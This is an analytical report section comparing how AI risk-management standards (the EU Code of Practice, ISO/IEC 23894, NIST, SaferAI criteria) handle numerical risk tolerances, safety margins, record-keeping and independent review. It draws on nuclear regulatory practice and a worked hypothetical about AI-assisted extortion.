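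Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The same duty applies if the provider can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so its forecasts of when it will reach the next tier help determine when it must act.

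A rule that providers must not release a model after finding its risk unacceptable is much stronger than ISO's advice to keep a risk under review, because a reviewer can check whether a provider broke the rule. Its weakness is that each provider sets the criteria for judging whether its own model's risk is acceptable.

### How large the safety margin should be

Before a provider accepts a risk under Measure 4.1, it must include an "appropriate" safety margin. The margin must allow for possible changes in the sources of risk (for instance, the model becoming more capable after the assessment), errors in the assessment, and failures of safeguards. A provider that searches for a qualified outside evaluator but can't appoint one must also account for the extra uncertainty.

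The measure doesn't specify a size or unit for the margin. A provider could divide its tolerance by 1.5, lower a threshold by ten points on a benchmark, or treat the model as if it were six months more advanced. These margins would be hard to compare, but Measure 7.2 does require providers to report the details of their margins to the AI Office.

Suppose the developer in the extortion example divides its tolerance of €10 million by a factor of 1.5. Its working limit is then about €6.7 million.

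| Assumption about the safeguards | Added loss per year | Below the €10 million tolerance? | Below the €6.7 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | €6 million | Yes | Yes |
| They fail together as often as in the joint test | €9.6 million | Yes | No |

The release decision depends on whether someone tested the two safeguards together. To pass using the joint test result, the developer would have to reduce the share of assisted use that gets past both safeguards from 32% to about 22%, or from 64 of the 200 test attempts to 44.

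A factor of 1.5 may also be too small. The analysts estimated the criminals' success rate with the model at 5%, with a range of 3% to 9%. At 9%, the model without safeguards would add €70 million a year, and the €6 million case would become €14 million, well over the tolerance. A factor of about 2.3 (70 ÷ 30) would cover this one uncertainty. It would lower the limit to €4.3 million, and both cases would fail.

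A standard could avoid arbitrary factors by requiring the developer to compare its tolerance with the top of the estimated range, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the central estimate. The margin would grow with the uncertainty, and the developer could shrink it by collecting better evidence. This works only if the developer estimates the range honestly. The range would also leave out scenarios that nobody modelled, so adding a fixed factor might still be sensible.

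### The harm figures that developers publish

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on setting a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Developers do better on the criterion that accepts a tolerance described in words. Meta scored 75% on it because it names catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from scams.

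Two companies give figures for the harm they most want to avoid:

- xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.
- OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Neither company says how likely such an event may be before it holds back a model. A severity alone can't serve as a limit, because it doesn't separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. xAI's wording fits both a one-in-ten chance each year of a $1 billion loss, which averages $100 million a year, and a one-in-a-million chance, which averages $1,000. Readers also can't take the figure as a promise of zero risk, since no developer could show that the probability was exactly zero.

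The figures don't show which company is more cautious, because that also depends on the probability each would accept. OpenAI's economic figure is more than 100 times xAI's, but OpenAI would still be the stricter of the two if it accepted only a one-in-a-million chance of its outcome and xAI accepted a one-in-100 chance.

Large thresholds also leave out harm that accumulates in small amounts. No single extortion attempt in the example comes near $1 billion. At €30 million a year, the losses added by the model would take more than 30 years to reach €1 billion.

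Limiting only the average loss would also be a mistake, because a limit of €10 million a year would allow a €10 billion loss once every 1,000 years. A sound tolerance therefore needs to set a maximum frequency for each of several loss sizes, with lower frequencies for larger losses.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has a similar gap. It quantifies the harm in a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, but they don't have to state a probability.

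Google DeepMind publishes less than xAI or OpenAI about the harm it wants to avoid. It links its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define the phrase. It also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) because it considers its misalignment levels exploratory.

These results describe frameworks from 2025, and developers may have changed their figures since. The main known revision from 2026 is Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which affects what happens after a limit is crossed. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length.

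### The nuclear regulator's numbers

The NRC's 1986 policy statement gives an example of a complete limit. It set the goal that reactor accidents should not raise an average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident by more than 0.1%, with a similar goal for cancer deaths. Analysts usually work with simpler figures derived for individual reactors: core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000 years. NRC staff treat these figures as guidelines and weigh them alongside other safety principles.

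Even a guideline helps readers interpret an estimate, because they can compare the two. In the generator example, the analyst who assumed independent failures put the risk from one path to core damage at a fiftieth of the guideline, while the analyst who looked for a common cause put it at a tenth.

The 0.1% goal also has a reason behind it, because it is set relative to risks that people already face. If we apply it loosely to the €20 million a year that criminals would extort without the model, it would allow an added loss of €20,000. The invented tolerance of €10 million allows a 50% increase. Money is not the same as deaths, and a useful AI model may justify more risk than this, but a developer who made the comparison would have to explain why.

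### Clauses that compare a developer with its rivals

Some frameworks tie the limit to what competitors do, through "marginal risk" clauses that let a developer count only the risk its model adds to what other models already cause. In the policy Stelling and colleagues rated, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework. Meta's critical threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a second model with the same abilities might never reach it.

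Such clauses have some merit. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals whom the developer in the extortion example refuses will use the rival's model. The developer's safeguards then annoy honest customers and prevent little crime. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

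But the rival can use the same argument. If both companies drop their safeguards, criminals extort an extra €30 million a year, and each company can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing. If both keep them, and the same requests get past both, the figure is €9.6 million.

Small increases also add up when developers compare each model with the one before it. If five successive models each raise the criminals' success rate by one percentage point, each increase is just within the tolerance, but together they add €50 million a year.

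OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the rival's. These conditions slow the decline in safeguards, but the second requires little of OpenAI if the rival has almost none.

The Code contains a narrower comparison, which exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. This is easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

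A limit on total harm has to compare a model's risk with the risk of having no model at all. This rule would sometimes block a model that makes nothing worse. A regulator could allow exceptions for such cases, but the developer shouldn't grant them.

### Risk that adds up across developers

Suppose five developers each release a model that adds €6 million a year, which is below the €6.7 million limit. If criminals use each model in a different set of attempts, the total is €30 million a year. That is three times the tolerance and as much as one model with no safeguards would add.

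The total is smaller if the same criminals try all five models, because they can extort each company only once per attempt. If each model's safeguards let through 20% of assisted use and fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The added loss is then about €20 million, still twice the tolerance. It stays at €6 million only if the same requests get past every developer's safeguards.

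None of the four sources limits this total. The Code's "overall systemic risk" means the combined risks of one model, so a provider can satisfy Measure 4.1 without considering other providers' models. The NRC's figures are also mostly per reactor. If all of the more than 90 US reactors were at the guideline frequency, core damage would be expected at one of them about once a century. But few people live near several plants, so the risk to any one person hardly grows with the number of plants. The five AI models all threaten the same companies, so the risk to each company does grow with the number of models.

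Somebody would have to set a total for acceptable risk and divide it among developers. Splitting €10 million equally among five developers gives each €2 million, before any margin, but a sixth would then need a share of the others' allowance or have to stay out of the market. The AI Office is the obvious body to add up the risk for Europe, since it receives reports on every signatory's models, but it would first need estimates in a common unit.

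### Who should choose the number

Companies currently choose their own risk tolerances, if they have any, and ISO and NIST leave this choice to the organisation. Developers know their models best and can revise a limit faster than a legislature can. A limit set in law might also be badly wrong when risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

The case against letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is that they earn the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. A company weighing its own gains and losses would probably accept more extortion than the victims would. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define risk thresholds, although they want companies to start defining them.

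Companies also have reasons not to set a numerical risk limit. According to CAUL OER Collective's *Risk assessment process*, a textbook chapter, boards may avoid defining criteria because they fear people will later say they were willing to accept a certain level of harm. SB 53 may add to this reluctance because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A prosecutor could more easily prove that a developer exceeded a limit of "€10 million a year" than that its risk was not "acceptable".

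Governments would face the same embarrassment. They also need staff who can judge the estimates. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Governments might also choose different limits from one another for a model that is available everywhere.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. But Stelling and colleagues scored almost all developers 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. The Code requires a provider to state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it doesn't require that they have any influence.

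A division of labour like the nuclear one seems the most workable. A public body would set the tolerance for harm to outsiders, and developers would choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards that keep each model within it. Until such a body exists, a standard could require each developer to publish its own numerical tolerance before estimating a model's risk. The public could then object to a specific number, which it can't do when a developer says only that the risk is "acceptable".

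### Verdicts on acceptance limits

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerance with a probability and a severity | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Measurable tiers or indicators | Absent | Partial | Present | Present |
| Reasons why the tiers keep risk within the tolerance | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present |
| A safety margin of a stated size | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
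| No release above the limit | Partial | Partial | Present | Present |
| A rule on comparisons with rivals | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| A limit on the total across developers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Outside input on the tolerance | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| **Overall** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The Code is rated "partial" on comparisons with rivals only because of the security exemption. SaferAI's rating on this point is based on how its researchers apply the criteria. They lowered Google DeepMind's score on risk tolerance partly because the company added a marginal risk clause.

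## Recording, updating and independently reviewing the estimate

The extortion model stayed within its €6.7 million limit when the analysts assumed that its two safeguards fail independently, but exceeded it when they used the joint test. A regulator who receives only the final figure can't tell which assumption produced it. The figure can also go out of date while the model is still on sale. A standard therefore needs rules on what to record, when to update the figure and who checks it.

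### What a reviewer needs to recalculate a number

To check an estimate, a reviewer needs the inputs and their sources, the assumptions, the calculation itself, the version of both the AI model and the analysis, and the reason for each change. Suppose the developer improves its filter after the joint test, and only 44 of 200 attempts now get past both safeguards. The estimate's history might look like this:

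| Version | Change | Reason | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First estimate, with the two failure rates multiplied | No joint test yet | €6 million |
| 1.1 | Joint failure rate of 32% | 64 of 200 attempts got past both safeguards | €9.6 million |
| 1.2 | Joint failure rate of 22% | Improved filter; 44 of 200 attempts got past both | €6.6 million |

The analysts corrected an error that had hidden more than a third of the loss, and the developer then reduced the loss with a better filter. Someone who saw only the first and last versions would miss both changes, because the two estimates are similar. If the developer improved the filter by studying the 64 attempts that got through, and then repeated the same 200 attempts, the 22% in version 1.2 is probably too low.

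In its guide on accepting PRAs, the nuclear regulator (NRC) expects documentation from which "the results can easily be reproduced and justified". This includes retrievable sources, a justification for each assumption, and interim results that let a reviewer trace the final figure back through the calculation. An AI standard could also require the developer to hand over the working spreadsheet or code, because a mistake in the calculation may not appear in a description of it.

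### The Code's Model Report

Signatories of the Code put most of this information in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how it decided to go ahead, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

A numerical risk model makes those conditions easy to state. Starting from version 1.2, the added loss reaches the developer's €10 million tolerance if any one of these inputs changes as shown:

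| Input | Value in the estimate | Value at which the loss reaches €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion attempts per year | 200 | 303 |
| Share of assisted use that gets past both safeguards | 22% | 33% |
| Success rate with the unprotected model | 5% | 6.5% |

Smaller changes can together have the same effect. With 250 attempts and a share of 28%, the loss is €10.5 million, although neither input has reached its own limit. A standard should therefore require a condition on the total as well as on individual inputs. Measure 7.2 doesn't require numbers, so a provider could write only that its justification fails if misuse becomes much more common.

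Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report its risk estimates, the results of its risk modelling, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and all test results that help to explain the risks. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

These samples let the office see what the model did instead of relying on the provider's scoring, but five samples could easily miss scoring errors. If the developer wrongly recorded 20 of its 200 test attempts as blocked, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of the 20. The office would need 27 samples for a 95% chance.

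A bigger gap is that the European Commission's text requires providers to describe the results of risk modelling but not the risk model itself. The AI Office could read that the added loss is €6.6 million but be unable to recalculate it. The office can ask for more, because providers must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods. However, they may leave this information scattered until the office asks for it, and by then the analysts may have forgotten why they chose an input.

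The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk, which can leave out the estimates and test results. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the office sees them.

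### When the provider has to update the estimate

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The measure gives five examples:

- one of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, or will;
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
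- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the tests or the assessment were materially inaccurate.

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it should finish them within a "reasonable" time. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, much like the history in the first table.

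Providers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an older safe one. The first exception could leave the extortion estimate out of date, because the number of attempts could rise from 200 to 320 while the model stays the same, and the added loss would exceed €10 million. The provider would still have to update the report if it had listed the number of attempts as a condition under Measure 7.2, so leaving conditions off that list also weakens the update rule.

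The word "materially" also causes a problem when changes are small. Five updates that each raise the loss by 8% may all seem minor, but together they raise it from €6.6 million to €9.7 million. The NRC's guide deals with this by requiring plant owners to consider the cumulative effect of changes they haven't yet added to the PRA.

The guide also separates routine maintenance of a PRA from an upgrade, such as adopting a method the plant's analysts haven't used before. Only an upgrade needs a new peer review of the affected parts. In the extortion example, entering a new police figure for the number of attempts would be maintenance, but replacing simple multiplication with a Bayesian network would be an upgrade. An AI standard could copy this rule almost unchanged, which would save developers from paying for a full review every time they correct an input.

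### How long records last

Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. This rule follows a list that includes the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the tests and their results, and the safeguards, but not the risk estimate. A separate paragraph after the rule covers key decisions and the reasons for choosing methods, but sets no retention period. A cautious provider would keep everything for ten years, but another could argue that it may delete the risk model sooner. Records of serious incidents have a separate minimum of five years.

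ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 in advising organisations to monitor and review risk management at every stage and to document the process and its outcomes. This is good advice, but an organisation could follow it by filing a one-page summary that gives the figure "€6.6 million" without any calculation.

In NIST's general framework, organisations plan periodic reviews and decide how often to hold them. One of the Profile's suggested actions is a document retention policy that preserves the history of tests. This action sets no minimum retention period and doesn't mention risk calculations.

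NIST AI 800-4, a separate document from the Profile, covers monitoring after release. This monitoring can supply numbers for the estimate that no test before release can, such as how many extortion attempts involve the model.

### Three different outside checks

Developers and regulators often speak of "independent review" without saying what the reviewer looks at. It can mean at least three things:

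| Check | What the outsider does | In the extortion example |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Measures what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Runs 200 attempts and counts how many each safeguard stops |
| Compliance audit | Checks whether the developer followed its policy or the law | Confirms that the developer tested both safeguards before release |
| Calculation review | Checks whether the estimate follows from the evidence | Objects that nobody has shown the safeguards to fail independently |

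A developer can pass a model test and a compliance audit even if its estimate is wrong. For version 1.0, a tester could confirm that refusal training stops 60% of attempts and the filter 50%, and an auditor could confirm that the developer ran both tests on time. The estimate of added loss would still be €3.6 million too low.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. This doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older safe model, or if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

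These evaluators must not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and they need expertise in the risk and in testing models. The provider may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission. Otherwise, the provider could train the model on the evaluators' questions or fix only the weaknesses they found.

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach any available reports by these evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. The provider must also explain how their input affected its decision, but it doesn't have to resolve their objections.

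Measure 8.1 provides for something closer to a compliance audit. Somebody, such as a head of internal audit, must assure the board or another independent body that the provider's processes and measures for managing systemic risk are adequate. External assurance is required only "as appropriate". An auditor could decide that an adequate process includes a correct calculation and check the arithmetic, but the measure doesn't require this, so an auditor could also approve the process after confirming only that the appropriate people held the necessary meetings.

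### How nuclear peer reviewers check a calculation

Nuclear peer review is the best-developed example of a calculation review. The reviewers check a PRA against the ASME/ANS standard. They also examine its methods and whether the analysts applied them correctly, judge its assumptions, and compare its results with those from similar plants.

The NRC wants reviewers who have done this kind of analysis themselves, not just reviewed it. They may not review any part of the PRA that they or their current direct supervisor worked on or supervised.

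*Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) describes the peer review procedure in detail. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry, wrote it for reactors that aren't cooled by ordinary water. The NRC notes that a later revision derives largely from the guide for conventional reactors, because the review process hardly depends on the technology.

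The plant's owner first assesses its own PRA. A team of reviewers then spends about a week on it in the sample schedule, and gives each supporting requirement a capability category or marks it "not met". The reviewers record their observations on a standard form and sort them into four types:

- a finding, which the owner must address for the PRA to be technically adequate;
- a suggestion, which the owner can ignore with no appreciable effect on the results;
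- a best practice, which other owners might want to copy;
- an unreviewed analysis method, which is too new or unfamiliar for the team to judge and has to go to other experts.

A finding on version 1.0 of the extortion estimate could look like this, assuming that a standard required joint tests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Test safeguards together before counting the effect of both |
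| Observation | The analysts multiplied failure rates of 40% and 50%, and no joint test supports this |
| Significance | Finding: the joint failure rate could be as high as 40%, which would double the added loss to €12 million |
| Possible resolution | Run both safeguards on the same attempts and use the measured joint rate |

Owners can close a finding through another peer review, the NRC, or an independent assessment. For an independent assessment, the Nuclear Energy Institute generally wants two qualified reviewers for each finding. If the finding was an error, the reviewers sample from across the PRA to check that the analysts corrected it everywhere. In the extortion example, they would look for the same multiplication in the developer's scenarios for invoice fraud and data theft. A finding with only paperwork left is "partially closed" and still counts as open in a licence application.

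The standard doesn't require owners to close every finding before they use a PRA. But for any finding that they haven't closed through an approved process, the NRC expects them to work out how it affects the decision in question, make any necessary changes and justify the result in writing. Poor records make this slower because, according to an NRC presentation on earthquake PRAs, its staff generally have to request more information when a finding's documentation doesn't show that the owner meets a requirement.

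Parts of this procedure would work badly for AI. The guide tells reviewers to strive for consensus and describes recorded dissent as "highly undesirable" for the owner. That may suit a mature field, but the five experts who estimated the effect of AI on malware development split into two camps with good arguments on both sides, so an AI review should make it easy to record disagreement. Reviewers would also label many methods "unreviewed" at first, because few people have built numerical risk models for AI and hardly any method is old enough to count as established practice.

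The most basic obstacle to peer review is the lack of a standard to review against. Without one, a reviewer who objects to multiplying the failure rates is only giving an opinion, and the developer can hire another reviewer who disagrees.

### Developers' commitments to outside review

SaferAI's criteria partly cover all three kinds of check, and developers score poorly on most of them. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail.

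Outside verification of safeguards is just as rare. For measures against theft, Anthropic and OpenAI score highest, at 25% each. For measures against misuse, OpenAI and G42 score highest, also at 25%, and both decide for themselves whether to seek outside verification. All twelve score 0% on promising not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

Another criterion, on outside validation of risk models, comes closest to nuclear peer review. Stelling and colleagues single out Anthropic, which expected its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling. That validation covers theft of the model but none of the main harms that people might use the model to cause. In the extortion example, an outsider would review the 2% chance of theft but not the 5% success rate, which affects the result much more.

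### Verdicts on records and review

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that let an outsider recalculate the estimate | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A version history with reasons | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Stated conditions for an update | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial |
| A minimum retention period | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
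| Outside testing of the model | Absent | Partial | Present | Present |
| Outside audit of compliance | Absent | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Independent review of the risk calculation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Written findings and a rule for closing them | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| **Overall** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The Profile's ratings for outside testing and audit are based on MEASURE 1.3 of NIST's general framework, which calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, so a colleague from another team would be enough. The Code is rated "partial" on written findings because providers attach evaluators' reports and explain how they used them. However, those reports concern tests of the model, and no measure specifies when a provider has dealt with an objection.

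## Combining the documents into one set of requirements

Where one of the four sources is weak, another is often stronger. The Code requires a version history, which ISO/IEC 23894 does not, and SaferAI's raters look for numerical thresholds that the Code leaves open. Combining the strictest passages on each demand into a quantitative standard would still take a lot of rewriting, because the sources define risk differently, assess different things and are binding to different degrees.

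### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, where risk involves a positive or negative deviation from an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. When providers are unsure how to read the appendix on types of systemic risk, the Code's recitals refer them to the Act's definition.

ISO/IEC 23894 warns, in a note to its clause on principles, that international standards have "significantly different definitions" of risk and that this often confuses people who try to follow them.

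The definitions lead to different numbers in the extortion example. With the improved filter, the model adds €6.6 million a year to other companies' losses. Suppose the developer expects to pay a tenth of that, €0.66 million, in compensation and could sell €5 million more than it planned. Under ISO 31000, the compensation and the extra sales are both risks to the developer's objectives, one bad and one good, and the release looks attractive on balance. Under the AI Act, neither matters, and the analyst has to consider the €6.6 million in losses to other companies. If a combined standard contained both definitions, a reviewer would have to accept either answer.

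An organisation can narrow the gap by making "cause no extra losses to others" one of its objectives, since the ISO definition then covers the same harm. Deussen conjectured that approaches to risk management differ in scope and focus but follow comparable processes. That seems right about the order of the steps, because nearly every approach has people identify risks, analyse them and then decide what to do. But following the same steps doesn't determine what the final number measures. A combined standard would have to adopt the AI Act's definition and forbid developers from subtracting their own gains from other people's losses.

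### An organisation, a system, a model or a policy

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 manages its own risks, so a bank that used the extortion model as a chatbot would consider the risks to the bank but might overlook the mid-sized companies that criminals attack with the same model. The Code covers general-purpose models but, according to its recitals, not AI systems, the products that companies build around a model. SaferAI's raters assess a written policy, so their result is a percentage, which can't be added to a loss in euros.

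An estimate can change a great deal depending on whether it covers a model or a system. Suppose criminals make 150 of their 200 attempts with the developer's own chatbot and 50 with a security-testing tool that another company has built on the same model. If the tool has the same safeguards, the chatbot adds €4.95 million in losses a year and the tool €1.65 million, for a model total of €6.6 million. A regulator who added the model's estimate to those for the two systems would get €13.2 million and count every loss twice.

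Now suppose the other company switches the safeguards off because they keep blocking legitimate security tests. The tool then adds €7.5 million, and the total rises to about €12.5 million, which is above the developer's tolerance of €10 million even though the developer tested its own chatbot properly. The European Commission's text partly covers this case. In a recital, providers recognise that they should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. A combined standard would also need a rule on which company estimates which part of the risk, and on how the tool's maker reports its figures to the developer.

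### From "should" to "will"

The sources also differ in what happens when a company ignores them. The table includes the nuclear standard for comparison.

| Source | What it applies to | Typical wording | If a company skips a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation's own risks | "Should" | Nothing happens, because nobody certifies compliance |
| The Profile | An organisation's work with generative AI | A suggested action | Nothing happens, because organisations choose the actions that fit |
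| The Code | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Will", often with "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" | It must show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in another way |
| SaferAI criteria | A published safety framework | A score from 0% to 100% | Its score falls |
| ASME/ANS standard | A reactor's PRA | An action with a checkable result | Peer reviewers mark the requirement "not met" |

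To fix this, a drafter has to replace verbs like "consider" as well as change "should" to "will". ISO, for example, advises considering time-related factors. If the Code required that "signatories will consider time-related factors", a provider could comply by thinking about them briefly, and a reviewer would have nothing to check. A reviewer could check whether a provider had followed "state the period that the estimate covers", even in a voluntary document.

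The Code partly defines its qualifiers. Its recitals explain that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced method. They also call for a level of detail proportionate to the risk. But another provision lets small and medium-sized companies shorten their Model Reports to reflect their size. A small company with a dangerous model therefore has grounds for a shorter report even though the risk calls for a longer one.

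### What NIST's crosswalk matches

The closest thing to an existing combination is the table, known as a crosswalk, in which NIST matches its general framework (not the Profile) to ISO/IEC 23894. It has one row for each of NIST's four functions. The row for the measure function looks like this, with the clause numbers removed:

| NIST function | Matching headings in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Measure: "Identified risks are assessed, analyzed, or tracked." | Improvement; defining risk criteria; identification of controls; assessment of consequences; assessment of likelihood; risk evaluation; monitoring and review; recording and reporting |

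A company that has filed its paperwork under ISO's headings can use this as an index to find where the same material belongs in NIST's framework. But the row only shows that both documents cover likelihood. The match would be equally correct for a company that estimates 200 attempts a year, with a range and a source, and for one that ticks a box marked "medium". The word "or" in NIST's summary weakens the match further, because a company that only tracks a risk fits the description.

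The crosswalk is rough even as an index. It lists recording and reporting under three of the four functions, so a company can't tell from the match what to record for each. ISO's clause on communication and consultation during the risk process has no match.

Someone who joins such tables together could match ISO's subclause on likelihood to NIST's measure function, match that function to Measure 3.4 of the Code, and wrongly conclude that a company with a low-medium-high chart has met a duty backed by fines. A crosswalk for a quantitative standard would need two more columns, one for the result each text requires and one for which text is stricter.

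### Company practice and the third draft of the Code

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared company practice with the third draft of the Code, whose Safety and Security section had sixteen commitments. For each measure, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, and quoted the relevant passages. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

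This is fairly good news for a drafter, because most of what the Code requires was not new to the industry, and the quotations provide wording that at least one company has been willing to publish.

The finding is easy to overstate, though, because five companies out of more than a dozen is fewer than half. A quotation can also be relevant to a measure but much less demanding. For example, Meta's aim of reducing risk to "moderate levels" is relevant to any measure on acceptable risk but sets no limit that a reviewer could apply. The mapping study makes no claim about legal compliance and takes no position on what the Code or the companies should do. The final chapter has ten commitments instead of sixteen, so the study's results can't be matched to it measure by measure.

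### The draft European standard on AI risk management

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a standard that comes closer to a set of requirements than ISO/IEC 23894 does. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), supports the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the whole life of a system. It excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", the main subject of ISO/IEC 23894, so a company that needed both would have to run two separate assessments.

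The draft uses the AI Act's definition of risk and adds a note that the probability of harm includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the extortion example, the 200 attempts are the exposure, and the companies' defences are the possibility of avoiding harm. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so the draft, unlike the nuclear standard, doesn't exclude deliberate attacks.

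However, the example might fall outside the draft for another reason. The draft counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or to interference with fundamental rights, which it defines as rights held by human beings. A manufacturer's loss of €5 million to criminals may therefore not count. The example would probably qualify if the criminals also leaked employees' personal data, but the harm to estimate would then be the loss of privacy, not the €5 million.

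Two definitions would cause trouble if somebody combined the draft with the Code:

- In the draft, "state of the art" means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and not necessarily the latest research. In the Code, it means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A provider that used an ordinary risk matrix could be at the state of the art in the first sense and well short of it in the second.
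- The draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society". Under the Code, a risk is acceptable if it meets the provider's own criteria.

Nothing in the draft's scope, introduction or definitions requires a figure for severity or acceptable risk. According to a note, the definition of severity "does not imply numerical measure". The clause on risk estimation takes up about two of the draft's 71 pages. A drafter of a quantitative standard could still borrow from the definition of verification, which lists "performing alternative calculations" as one way to confirm that a company has met a requirement. This is very close to an independent review of a risk calculation, which hardly any AI text provides for.

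The draft is not yet a standard. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026), the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. National bodies then opened it for comment at different times. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), did so from May to July, while the German edition of *AI Risk Management* stayed open until 11 November. As of early December, no result of the vote seems to be public. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the draft as under development, and a standards catalogue forecasts publication at the end of March 2027.

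That date could slip. A companion draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act only in October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. When the EU officially recognises a standard as harmonised, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

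The risk management draft may change very little if the vote on it is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the organisations skip the final formal vote after a positive vote and leave all comments for the next version. Requests made in the 2026 comment period for numerical estimates might therefore not be addressed until a second edition.

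### A route for a stricter text

The draft applies to AI systems rather than models, so it won't settle what developers of the most advanced models must calculate. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models. It directs providers to the Code instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

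The Code leaves room for a stricter standard. A recital in the European Commission's text allows signatories, in some cases, to meet the Safety and Security chapter's demands by using an international standard, as far as the standard covers the same matters. ISO/IEC 23894 is an international standard, but it names no method, so a provider could hardly use it to show that it had estimated a risk by state-of-the-art methods. An international standard with checkable requirements for estimates would be far more useful to providers and the AI Office.

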